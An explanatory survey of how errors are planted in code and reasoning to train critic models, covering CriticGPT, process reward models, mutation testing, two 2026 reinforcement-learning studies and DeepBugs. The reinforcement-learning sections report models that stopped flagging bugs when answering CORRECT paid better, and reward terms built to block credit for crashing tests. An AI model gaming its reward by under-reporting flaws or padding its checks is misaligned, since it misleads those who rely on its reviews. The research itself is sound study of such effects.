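# Automatically injected errors as training data for critic models

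## Why critics are trained on planted errors, and how people planted them

A critic is a model that takes a task and an answer to it and reports what is wrong with the answer. The task may be a mathematics problem, a request for a program or a text to summarise, and the answer usually comes from a language model. Developers use critics to pick the best of many candidate answers, to reward a model during training, and to help human reviewers catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. A critic learns from flawed answers in which somebody has marked the flaw, and such answers are scarce. One way to get more is to deliberately put an error into a good answer. This is called an injected, or planted, error, and whoever planted it knows where it is and what it is. A natural error is one that a person or a model made while trying to solve the task. Either a person or a program can plant errors.

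### What a critic reports, and why examples are scarce

The simplest critic returns a score. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a summary contained flaws. They measured how suspect the summary was by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Such a score can rank answers, but it doesn't show a reader where the flaws might be.

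Other critics return the location of an error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,400 step-by-step mathematical solutions. For each one, a critic must name the earliest wrong step or report that every step is right. The critic looks for the earliest error because it becomes unclear whether the steps after it are correct. If step 4 gives x = 2 where it should give x = 3, step 5 may do correct algebra on the wrong number, and experts could disagree about whether step 5 is an error.

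A written critique carries the most information. CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4 in 2024, quoted fragments of a program and commented on each. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes a critic for software agents that work through many actions. For each of twelve categories of error, the critic reports whether it found the error, on what evidence, and how the agent might recover.

Critics need training examples whose mistakes have already been located, and locating them is slow even for experts. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and made them pass an exam. The annotators still hesitated over competition problems, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more joined when the three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts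 could agree. Among the flawed solutions kept in Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level subset, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for critics that judge reasoning step by step.

### Outcome and process reward models

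Much of this work concerns critics that return scores, which researchers call reward models because developers often use the score as a reward in training. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. Its labels are easy to produce when the problem has a known final answer, because a script can check the solution's answer against it. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step for correctness, so training it requires step labels, which mark individual steps as "correct" or "incorrect".

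The usual training objective for a PRM is the cross-entropy loss, summed over steps. In the form that *SPARE* (2025) gives, with slightly simpler symbols, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right]$$

Here K is the number of steps, y_i is 1 if step i is correct and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability the critic assigns to step i being correct after reading the problem and the solution up to that step. Training lowers the loss. Suppose only the last step of a three-step solution is wrong, so the labels are 1, 1 and 0. A critic that outputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.36, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If it had also given the wrong step 0.9, that step alone would have added 2.30 to the loss. The ORM loss has the same form but only one term, for the whole solution.

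In practice the sum often stops early. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training label as the position of the first wrong step, for the same reason ProcessBench gives. To compare whole solutions, a developer must combine the step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is right if one treats the steps as independent. Other groups take the lowest score.

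Final answers are easy to check, but a solution can reach the right one by bad reasoning, and the outcome label then marks it as good. Among the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, 3.5% of solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, while in Omni-MATH the share was 51.8%. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) sensibly recommends outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest.

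### Precision, recall and F1

A critic can fail by missing errors or by inventing them, and one number rarely captures both. Suppose a critic reviews 100 programs, of which 40 contain a bug. It flags 50 programs, and 30 of those really are buggy. Its precision, the share of flagged programs that have a bug, is 30/50, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of buggy programs that it flags, is 30/40, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

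$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

ProcessBench also reports an F1, but Zheng and colleagues define it as the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. In the example above, those accuracies are 30/40 and 40/60, assuming the critic also located the error correctly each time, so the ProcessBench F1 is 0.71. That is close to the ordinary F1, but the two can differ widely. A critic that flags every solution has precision 0.40, recall 1 and an ordinary F1 of 0.57, but its ProcessBench F1 is zero because it gets every correct solution wrong. F1 scores from bug-detection papers are therefore not comparable with those from ProcessBench.

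Precision and recall are defined more loosely for written critiques. In the CriticGPT paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) call a critic more precise if each of its claims is more likely to be true, and say it has better recall if it is more likely to catch a given planted bug. They found that critiques with more claims catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms and nitpicks. They did not know which tradeoff would be best.

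### Tampering: how OpenAI's contractors planted bugs

Before CriticGPT, Saunders and colleagues asked workers to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and to write down the criticism a good reviewer should make. Other workers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could see a model's critiques. That study used planted flaws to measure how much critiques helped people find errors. For CriticGPT, OpenAI made planted flaws most of the training data and called the planting "tampering".

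A contractor took a programming request and the code ChatGPT had written for it, then edited part of the code to introduce a subtle bug. In one example from the paper, a function should return a list of n empty lists. The edited version uses `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times, so changing one entry changes them all. The contractor then described the bug as if they had just caught it in code review. The researchers also asked contractors to generate three critiques with a critic model and check that at least one missed the bug. If the critic caught it too easily, the contractor was to try a trickier one. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

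The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the tampered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. OpenAI trained a reward model on many such rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was also used to train ChatGPT.

One could skip the tampering and simply have people rank critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons against it:

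- Matters of style sway the rankings and can make a critic look better than it is.
- Contractors may be unable to check an obscure claim.
- They may not notice what a critique has left out.
- Many ordinary answers contain no serious bug, so a critique of them has little to teach.

A planted bug helps with all of these because the person ranking the critiques knows at least one bug that a good critique must mention. The code is still mostly ChatGPT's, so it resembles what the critic will see in use more closely than an old dataset of bugs would.

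The paper supports planting bugs with two findings. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was an unmodified, low-rated ChatGPT answer, and agreed significantly more often when it contained a planted bug with a description attached. McAleese and colleagues credit the better agreement to the reference description, but a natural bug can have one too, once somebody has found it and written it up. Planting may therefore matter mainly because it reliably provides the description. The second finding is that critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. This result is less firm than it sounds, because GPT-4 stood in for the human raters in that comparison, and the researchers only suspect that the cause was a poor reward model produced by noisy rankings.

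Planted bugs are not drawn from the natural distribution of model errors, a drawback the paper acknowledges. A critic trained on them therefore faces distribution shift, meaning the errors it meets in use differ from those it was trained on. To see how much this mattered, the researchers kept a second test set of natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already reported. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. Before the team added a search procedure that lengthened CriticGPT's critiques, the model had learned to pass over many types of error that were rare among the planted ones.

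Although CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs, raters preferred its critiques of natural bugs to human ones in 63% of cases. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that the CriticGPT paper reports preferences or comparisons between critiques rather than a count of the bugs found and missed. The natural bugs in that test were also ones that a person had already noticed, so they were probably easier to find than most.

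McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, hoping that these would be more like the bugs models make on their own, but they left this for future work.

### Labelling natural errors instead

The alternative to planting errors is to find natural ones and mark them. The best-known human effort is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Positive and neutral steps were both correct and easy to verify, but only positive steps advanced the solution. All other steps were negative. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, which might have biased them towards one route.

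The project ran in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own when all were bad, which proved cumbersome. In the second, they read a complete solution and stopped at the first negative step. Labellers qualified by agreeing with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and were tested again as they worked.

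Lightman and colleagues chose solutions for labelling that ended in a wrong answer but that their current best PRM rated highly, since the PRM must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. OpenAI's tamperers later followed much the same principle when they looked for bugs that a critic would miss. Unlike the tamperers, who inserted the bugs themselves, the PRM800K labellers still had to find the error.

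Monte Carlo labelling needs no human labeller. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) used a model to finish the solution eight times from a given step, then compared each result with the known final answer. A "hard" label marks the step correct if any continuation reaches that answer. A "soft" label is the fraction that do, so a step from which one continuation in eight succeeds gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.125. The method requires a known answer, and it measures how likely a step is to lead to that answer rather than whether the step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) explains that the model writing the continuations may recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one, and the label will be wrong in either case.

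### What a machine has to take over

Planting an error removes the need to search for one, and a program can plant far more errors than a contractor can. To replace the contractor, the program must do three things. It must choose where to put each error, which determines what kinds of mistakes appear in the critic's training data and how often. It must make the change, ideally one that a real programmer or model might have made. And it must ensure that the label is correct, meaning that the altered answer is wrong at the marked place and the rest was already right.

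A contractor who understands the code does all of this more or less at once, but the jobs are separate. Swapping a "less than" for a "less than or equal to" requires no understanding of the code, while knowing whether the swap breaks the program can require a lot. OpenAI's check against a critic would not have shown whether an edit broke the program, because it measured how hard a bug was to spot, and an edit that breaks nothing is the hardest to spot.

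## Mutation operators: small rule-based code changes checked by tests

Software testers were planting errors by rule decades before anyone trained a critic on them. Richard Lipton proposed the method, mutation testing, as a student in 1971, and published it with Richard DeMillo and Fred Sayward in 1978 as a way to measure how good a program's tests are. A tester makes a small change to a working program, and if every test still passes, the tests may have a gap. People who build training data for critics also change programs by rule and run tests on them, but they trust the tests to show which changes broke the program, and they use the broken programs as training data.

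### Operators and the hypotheses behind them

A mutation operator is a fixed rule that makes one small change to a program, producing a mutant. A traditional tool applies each operator wherever it fits, so even a short program has many mutants and a large code base has too many to run. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google limits the number by making at most one mutant per line and skipping code such as logging statements, where a mutant would rarely lead to a useful test. Google uses the first five operator families below, and the last two are common elsewhere.

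| Operator family | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational operator replacement | A comparison | `a > b` becomes `a >= b` |
| Arithmetic operator replacement | A calculation | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |
| Logical connector replacement | The way two conditions combine | `p and q` becomes `p or q` |
| Unary operator insertion | The sign or truth value of an expression | `if ready` becomes `if not ready` |
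| Statement block removal | One or more whole statements | The body of an `if` disappears |
| Constant change | A number, range limit or index | `n - 1` becomes `n - 2` |
| Variable replacement | The variable that an expression uses | `width` becomes `height` |

A program can apply any of these rules without a description of what the code is for. Two hypotheses are meant to justify such crude edits. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) defines the first as the claim that most programmers write code that is correct or differs only slightly from correct code. If so, a small edit to correct code should resemble a mistake a programmer might make. The second hypothesis, the coupling effect, is that tests that detect simple errors also tend to detect complicated ones. A test suite that catches the mutants should then also catch real bugs, including those that don't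 resemble any mutant.

### Killed, surviving and equivalent mutants

A test kills a mutant if the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it. For that to happen, the test must run the changed line, the change must alter some value, and the wrong value must reach an output that the test checks. A mutant survives if it passes every test. Consider a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

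```python
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

The table gives the results of the original and three mutants on three inputs.

| Version | Input (1, 2) | Input (2, 1) | Input (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `a > b` becomes `a < b` | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `a > b` becomes `a >= b` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The `if` block disappears | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Changing "greater than" to "less than" makes the function return the smaller number. The input (2, 1) kills this mutant, because it returns 1 where the original returns 2. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal" changes the result of the comparison only when the two numbers are equal. The mutant then returns `a` instead of `b`, which is the same number, so no input can kill it. It is an equivalent mutant, one that behaves exactly like the original and contains no bug.

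Now suppose that (1, 2) is the only test. It kills the "less than" mutant, but the other two survive. One survivor is correct, while the other is wrong because it always returns its second argument. The test results don't show whether a surviving mutant is equivalent to the original program or the tests are too weak to expose it.

The ambiguity also affects the mutation score, the usual measure of a test suite. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) gives this score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones. The score in the example is 1/2, but a tester who didn't recognise the equivalent mutant would compute 1/3. No general procedure can prevent such mistakes, because program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike.

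An equivalent mutant wastes some of a tester's time, but it does more harm in a critic's training data, where it is a correct program labelled "buggy". The simple remedy is to keep only killed mutants, since a failing test proves that the behaviour changed. But this also discards every real bug that the tests miss. With (1, 2) as the only test, a dataset builder would throw away the mutant that always returns `b`, although it is badly wrong. The remaining mutants tend to be bugs that ordinary tests already find, and people arguably need a critic least for those.

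### How well mutants stand in for real bugs

Researchers have mostly studied how closely mutants resemble real bugs by checking whether tests that detect mutants also detect the real ones. Andrews (2005) examined programs with known faults and large pools of tests, and concluded that mutants were similar to real faults. Hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. Similarly, the bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted were harder for people to catch than ChatGPT's natural ones. Rule-based mutation may avoid this bias because nobody is trying to make each bug subtle.

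*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2024) presented experiments, first published in 2014, on 357 real faults in five open-source applications. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. This correlation held independently of code coverage (how much of the code the tests run), which matters because tests that run more code would tend to detect more of both.

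Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google developers had recently fixed, generated mutants on the lines that each fix affected, and ran the tests from before and after the fix. They counted a mutant as coupled to a bug if it survived in the buggy version but died in the fixed version, where the developer had added a test for the bug. Such a mutant would have pointed the developer to the missing test before the bug did any damage. They found at least one coupled mutant for 1,043 of the bugs, or 70%.

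*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compares 32,002 mutants, made by 31 operators, with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. A dataset built by sampling mutants at random would therefore consist mostly of mutants that are not strongly coupled to any known fault.

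The bugs at Google that had no coupled mutant suggest what such a dataset would lack. Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of these 459 bugs. For 14, the existing operators were too narrow, such as a deletion rule that skipped `return` and `break` statements. Another 13 would have needed an operator that Google had left out. Bugs involving a wrong identifier, such as a variable name, made up a notable share of the sample, but adding operators for identifiers can quadruple the number of mutants. The remaining 23 have no obvious operator because the error lay in a configuration, a protocol or the choice of algorithm. They conclude that mutation testing can help check whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm.

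This evidence concerns tests, and it supports training critics on mutants less than it seems to. Coupling means that the same test catches the mutant and the bug, which can happen even if the two look nothing alike. A critic that reads code must learn from errors that resemble the ones it will meet. Whether mutants resemble them depends on the competent programmer hypothesis, and *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* describes the evidence for it as inconclusive. Google's bugs don't offer it much support either. A mutant differs from the correct program in one place, whereas the median fix touched 46.5 lines in three files, although a fix may include more than the bare repair.

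### A bug detector trained on mutants of short Python programs

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) followed the textbook procedure almost exactly to build the training data for *Honesty Is a Race*. They started from the reference solutions to all 974 problems in MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks. Their mutations swapped comparison, arithmetic and boolean operators, shifted constants, ranges and indices by one, and dropped conditions. Each mutant contained one such change, and they kept it only if it failed at least one hidden test while the reference solution passed all of them. This left 7,358 bugs across 726 problems, or about ten per problem.

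One problem asks for the nth term of an arithmetic progression. The reference solution returns `a + (n - 1) * d`, and a mutant returns `a + (n - 2) * d`. For a = 1, d = 2 and n = 5, the reference returns 9 and the mutant returns 7.

The model sees the problem and one version of the program, and answers either CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must also supply a counterexample, which is a single call to the function with literal arguments. A script then runs the reference program and the program under review on that input. It accepts the counterexample if the reference runs without error and the program under review returns something different, raises an exception or times out. In mutation testing, this is called killing the mutant. The counterexample makes a BUGGY verdict checkable. Without it, a lucky guess would look the same as a real discovery. A CORRECT verdict can't be checked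 this way, because no single input can show that a program is right.

The training set for reinforcement learning has 11,076 prompts over 545 problems, half with a buggy program and half with a correct one. Each reference solution appears once for each of its mutants, so there are about ten distinct buggy programs for every distinct correct one. The evaluation set has 337 mutants and 337 correct programs from another 181 problems that the model never trains on.

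Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small open coding model, on 1,059 examples. They used the correct program for each of the 545 training problems and, for 514 of those problems, also a mutant with a counterexample taken from the test it failed.

| Measure on held-out programs | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs called buggy | 62% | 66% |
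| Correct programs called correct | 71% | 80% |
| Counterexamples that are valid | 61% | 73.5% |

Because half of the programs are buggy, we can calculate from the first two rows that precision rose from 0.68 to 0.77 and recall from 0.62 to 0.66. The model mainly learned to raise fewer false alarms. The gain in recall isn't much larger than the sampling error, which Bottman and Oblomkov put at up to 2.7 points for each figure. After the same training, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, another small model, correctly classified 65% of buggy programs and 74% of correct ones. Both models therefore missed about a third of the bugs, even though each bug was confined to a single place in a short function.

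The outcome depended on the rewards. The model earned a fixed reward b = 0.3 whenever it answered CORRECT, even on a buggy program, and a reward r for a valid counterexample. A wrong BUGGY verdict or a failed counterexample earned nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov chose these rewards to imitate a setting where the tests miss the bug. If p is the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid, looking for a bug in a buggy program earns pr on average, while answering CORRECT always earns b. The ratio pr/b therefore measures how well looking for a bug is rewarded relative to answering CORRECT.

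| Training run | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start of reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% |
| pr/b = 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| pr/b = 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| pr/b = 2 | 74% | 79% |
| pr/b = 3 | 93% | 45% |
| pr/b = 1.25, buggy programs only | 100% | 0% |

These are single runs of 100 steps, except for the last, which had 30. Below a ratio of 1, the model stopped reporting bugs. At 1.25, its bug reports fell to zero and then partly recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the dip to the correct half of the data, because learning to answer CORRECT on correct programs also shifts the model towards CORRECT on buggy ones. They estimate that the ratio had to exceed about 2.1 for bug reports to increase from the start. At 3, the effect reversed, and the model called more than half of the correct programs buggy. Without any correct programs, it called everything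 buggy. Even perfectly verified mutants can therefore produce a useless critic if the correct programs are missing or the rewards are badly set.

### Mutating the model's own patch

MBPP functions are only a few lines long. SWE-smith, a 2025 system for making training tasks, applies similar rules to whole repositories, where a model has to search many files. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses repositories, but it mutates the fix that the model has just written. The model reads an issue from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in real Python projects, then writes a patch and a test to check it. The test acts as a critic that accepts or rejects patches, and its failing assertions (individual checks) are the critique.

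A model that writes both a patch and its test can easily misunderstand the issue in the same way in both, so that the test accepts a wrong patch. Mohsin and colleagues therefore run the test on patches that are known to be wrong. Fixed operators and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, make eight variants of the patch, with faults in five classes: boundary, value, logic, control flow and effect. A variant counts as wrong if it fails the benchmark's own tests, which the model never sees. Mohsin and colleagues discard the variants that pass, which removes equivalent mutants along with any bugs the benchmark would miss. They also add any of the model's other attempts at the same issue that fail, so the set contains natural errors as well as injected ones.

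A variant counts as killed only if an assertion fails. A crash earns nothing, which prevents the model from collecting credit for a broken test. Surviving variants go back to the model, which can revise its patch or test up to three times. The total reward is

$$R = 3.0\,C + 1.0\,V + 0.4\,E + 0.2\,P$$

C is 1 if the patch passes the benchmark's tests and 0 otherwise. E and P are smaller terms for choosing a sensible place to edit and for reproducing the problem before editing. V scores the test:

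$$V = \frac{\text{wrong patches killed}}{\text{wrong patches in the set}} + 0.5\,[\text{all killed}] + h$$

The bracket equals 1 if the test kills the whole set and 0 otherwise. The last term, h, is −0.5 if the test accepts the model's own patch when it is wrong, −0.25 if it rejects that patch when it is right, and 0 if the verdict is correct. Suppose the set has eight wrong patches. If a test kills six of them and correctly accepts the model's patch, V is 0.75. Killing all eight would raise V to 1.5. If the test kills six but accepts a wrong patch from the model, V is only 0.25. The terms other than C vary by at most 2.6 in total, so a correct patch always scores higher than an incorrect one, however good the test is.

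Mohsin and colleagues also divide credit among the assertions. Each killed variant is worth a fixed amount, split equally among the assertions that detect it, so a redundant assertion earns less than one that finds something new. For example, if two assertions both detect one variant, only the second detects another, and each variant is worth 1, the first assertion gets 0.5 and the second gets 1.5. The model gets this extra credit only on attempts that score above average for the issue, and only if the patch is correct or the test kills every wrong patch in the set.

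The worked example combines two real runs, one on the plotting library Matplotlib and one on the web framework Django. A validation rule rejects a legal separator character, so a correct fix must accept that character while still rejecting malformed input. The model's patch changes eleven lines in one file. The eight variants consist of two boundary faults, two value faults, two control-flow faults, one logic fault and one effect fault. A test that only checks that the reported input no longer causes an error would catch at most one of them. The final test asserts specific outputs for inputs chosen to separate the fault classes, and it catches all eight without a crash.

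That sounds conclusive, but eight is a small number. Mohsin and colleagues give a formula for how many further variants might survive after a fixed test has killed M randomly drawn ones. With 95% confidence, the survival rate is at most

$$\rho \le 1 - 0.05^{1/M}$$

For M = 8 the bound is 31%, which is optimistic here because the model could revise its test after seeing which variants survived. The separate audit of frozen tests uses at least 32 fresh variants, and the bound for 32 is 8.9%. The example also can't demonstrate how credit is shared, because which assertion killed which variant wasn't recorded.

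For the ablations, Mohsin and colleagues started with a model already trained to imitate selected repair attempts, trained it on 230 issues, and evaluated it on the other 270. Precision here means the share of accepted patches that are correct, whereas a bug detector's precision is the share of flagged programs that contain bugs.

| Training setup | Issues solved at first attempt | Precision of the test |
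|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Reward for patches and tests, no credit per assertion | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Full method | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Credit shuffled among assertions | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| No variants | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Crashes count as kills | 39.6% | 33.0% |
| No revision rounds | 40.0% | 40.1% |

Rewarding correct patches alone barely improved the tests, and most of the gain in precision came from scoring tests against wrong patches. Removing the variants hurt results the most. The differences in solved issues are less certain, because one issue is about 0.4 points. The full method solved 13 more issues than the run without variants, and some of the other gaps are only half that size. Even with the full method, the tests' precision was 41.7%, so more than half of the patches they accepted were wrong.

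The credit rule encourages needlessly strict tests, because an assertion earns credit for rejecting wrong patches but loses none for rejecting a correct one. In a separate experiment, Mohsin and colleagues added a penalty for rejecting correct patches. This raised the share of correct alternative patches that the tests accepted from 78% to 84%, without reducing the rejection rate for wrong ones.

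### Language models as mutant generators

A language model can read the patch and write a plausible wrong version of it, so it isn't limited to a list of operators. Mohsin and colleagues compared four ways of making the variants. Three of them used a language model alongside the fixed operators: a weak model the same size as the one being trained, a related model from the same family, and a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8.

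| Source of variants | Issues solved | Precision of the test | Training issues with every variant killed | New variants detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed operators only | 40.4% | 35.0% | 100% | 66% |
| With a weak model | 41.1% | 37.5% | 99% | 71% |
| With a related model | 41.9% | 39.8% | 95% | 78% |
| With Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0% | 41.7% | 88% | 85% |

With fixed operators alone, the model learned to kill every variant on every training issue, yet its tests detected only 66% of the new variants generated after each test was final. It had probably learned the patterns those operators produce. Claude's variants were harder to kill in training and led to better tests. The improvement in precision is the stronger evidence of this, because it is measured against the benchmark's verdicts rather than more variants. Fixed operators still provided a good part of the benefit, since a model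 trained without any variants had a precision of only 29.5%. These results come from one system and cover only variants of a patch the model has just written, so they don't show whether a strong model would also be worth its cost for mutating finished code.

Mohsin and colleagues then made the wrong patches gradually less like those used in training. The table shows the share of these patches that each model's tests rejected.

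| Source of wrong patches | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators used in training | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| Operators kept out of training | 64% | 73% | 84% |
| A language model kept out of training | 58% | 68% | 79% |
| Natural errors by other systems | 51% | 62% | 74% |

They attribute the fall from 91% to 74% to distribution shift. But the original model, which had no training on these variants, has an even larger fall in its rejection rate, from 72% to 51%. This suggests that natural errors are harder to detect in themselves, in which case a critic's score on mutants would overstate its ability even if training had not specialised it. Reinforcement learning adds 11 or 12 points over the imitation stage for every source, including natural errors. The planted variants may not account for all of that gain, because the training set also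 included the model's own failed patches.

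## DeepBugs: a detector trained on seeded naming errors

Checking mutants with tests limits a dataset to programs that run and have good tests, and much published code does neither. In *DeepBugs*, Pradel and Sen (2018) avoided this limit by using rules to change millions of JavaScript expressions without running any of them. They then trained small neural networks to tell the changed expressions from the originals. DeepBugs is the first clear case of a neural bug detector whose training bugs were all artificial.

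DeepBugs looks for mistakes that can be detected from the names in code. A programmer who reads `setTimeout(delay, fn)` may notice that the arguments are swapped, because `setTimeout` expects a function first and a waiting time second. Most analysis tools ignore names, so they would treat `setTimeout(a, b)` the same way. In many languages a compiler would reject the call because the types don't match, but JavaScript has no declared types, so the names are often the only clue.

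### Three transformations and an unchecked assumption

Pradel and Sen built a separate detector for each of three kinds of mistake. A program collects the relevant expressions from every file, keeps each one as a correct example, and makes one incorrect example from it.

| Detector | Change | Original | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped function arguments | Exchange the first two arguments of a call | `done(error, result)` | `done(result, error)` |
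| Wrong binary operator | Replace the operator with a different one, chosen at random | `i <= length` | `i % length` |
| Wrong operand | Replace one operand with another from the same file | `bits << 2` | `bits << next` |

The operator rule is a cruder version of the mutation operators that software testers use, since it can turn a comparison into a calculation. Pradel and Sen are a little more careful with the operand rule, taking the replacement from the same file because a programmer might type a nearby name by accident.

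The labels are based on the assumption that most existing code is correct, so the original expression is probably right and a random change to it is probably wrong. A bug that was already in the corpus is therefore mislabeled as correct. Swapping the arguments of a function that returns the larger of two numbers doesn't change the result, but this equivalent mutant is still labeled "incorrect".

Mislabeled examples do less damage than one might expect if they are scattered among millions of correctly labeled ones. If programmers write `max(a, b)` about as often as `max(b, a)`, each form appears in the training data with both labels, so training doesn't push the classifier to favor either. An earlier hand-written detector for swapped arguments needed a list of functions, such as `flip` and `transpose`, where reversed order is normal. Pradel and Sen's detector has to learn these exceptions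 from the data.

### How name vectors expose a swapped argument

A neural network takes numbers as input, so DeepBugs converts each name into a vector, a list of numbers. With arbitrary vectors, `err` would be no closer to `error` than to `width`. Pradel and Sen therefore used Word2Vec, a method from language processing that trains a small network to predict a word from the words around it. In DeepBugs, the "words" are program tokens, and the context is the ten tokens on each side. Names that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

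Only the 10,000 most frequent tokens get their own vector of 200 numbers. The training files contain about 2.4 million different tokens, but these 10,000 account for over 90% of all occurrences.

For a function call, the detector takes the names of the function, the object it belongs to and the first two arguments. It adds the parameter names from the function's definition, if it can find them, and short codes for the types of any literal arguments. Encoded as numbers and joined end to end, these inputs form a list of 1,210 numbers. A network with a single hidden layer of 200 units turns this list into a probability that the call is wrong.

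One of the bugs it found was in a JavaScript library from the company Apigee, where `done` expects an error followed by a result:

```javascript
promises[0](error, result).then(function(res, err) {
    p.done(res, err);
});
```

Suppose the training files contain the correct call `done(error, result)`. The swapping rule adds `done(result, error)` as an incorrect example. The training data may not include a call to `done` with the names `res` and `err`, but their vectors are close to those of `result` and `error`, so the input for `done(res, err)` resembles the incorrect example much more than the correct one. The classifier then reports a probable bug. The classifier can be small because the vectors already encode which names are related.

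The Word2Vec embeddings in DeepBugs capture similarity of meaning only loosely, because they group names that programmers use in similar contexts, even if the meanings differ. The closest name to `msg` is `message`, with a similarity of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the next is `error`, with 0.46.

### Accuracy on planted bugs

The corpus contains 150,000 files from open-source projects, with duplicates removed, totaling 68.6 million lines. Pradel and Sen trained on 100,000 files and applied the same three rules to the other 50,000 to make a test set. Half of the examples in each set are originals and half contain a planted error, so guessing would be 50% accurate. To measure how much the learned vectors help, they also trained detectors with a random vector for each name.

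| Detector | Training examples | Accuracy with random vectors | Accuracy with learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped function arguments | 1.45 million | 93.88% | 94.70% |
| Wrong binary operator | 4.90 million | 89.15% | 92.21% |
| Wrong operand | 4.90 million | 84.79% | 89.06% |

Learned vectors improve every detector compared with random vectors, but they add less than one point for swapped arguments. Random vectors carry no information about which names are related, so the classifier must get most of its accuracy from remembering where particular common names usually go.

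These figures measure how well the detectors recognise code changes made by the rules that generated their training data. The test labels rest on the same unchecked assumption as the training labels, and natural errors affect the figures only as noise.

### Warnings on real code

To test whether the detectors could find natural errors, Pradel and Sen ran them on the 50,000 unmodified test files. They sorted each detector's warnings by probability and read the top 50.

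| Detector | Bugs | Code quality problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped function arguments | 23 | 0 | 27 |
| Wrong binary operator | 37 | 7 | 6 |
| Wrong operand | 35 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 95 | 7 | 48 |

Pradel and Sen report a precision of 68%, counting warnings about both bugs and code quality problems as correct. A code quality problem is code that works but is fragile or inefficient, such as a loop with the condition `i !== len` instead of `i < len`. If only bugs count, precision is 63%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they counted a warning as a false alarm whenever they were unsure what the programmer had intended. This is a good result for detectors trained without any labelled real bugs.

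The detectors rank differently in the two evaluations. The swapped-argument detector had the highest accuracy on planted bugs, but more than half of its top warnings on real code were false alarms. Accuracy on planted bugs didn't predict which detector would be most useful, even among three very similar ones.

Many of the false alarms came from badly chosen names. In `cs[i].width + each`, for example, `each` holds a number, but few programmers would give a number that name. A classifier trained on planted errors learns to flag unusual code, which is only sometimes wrong.

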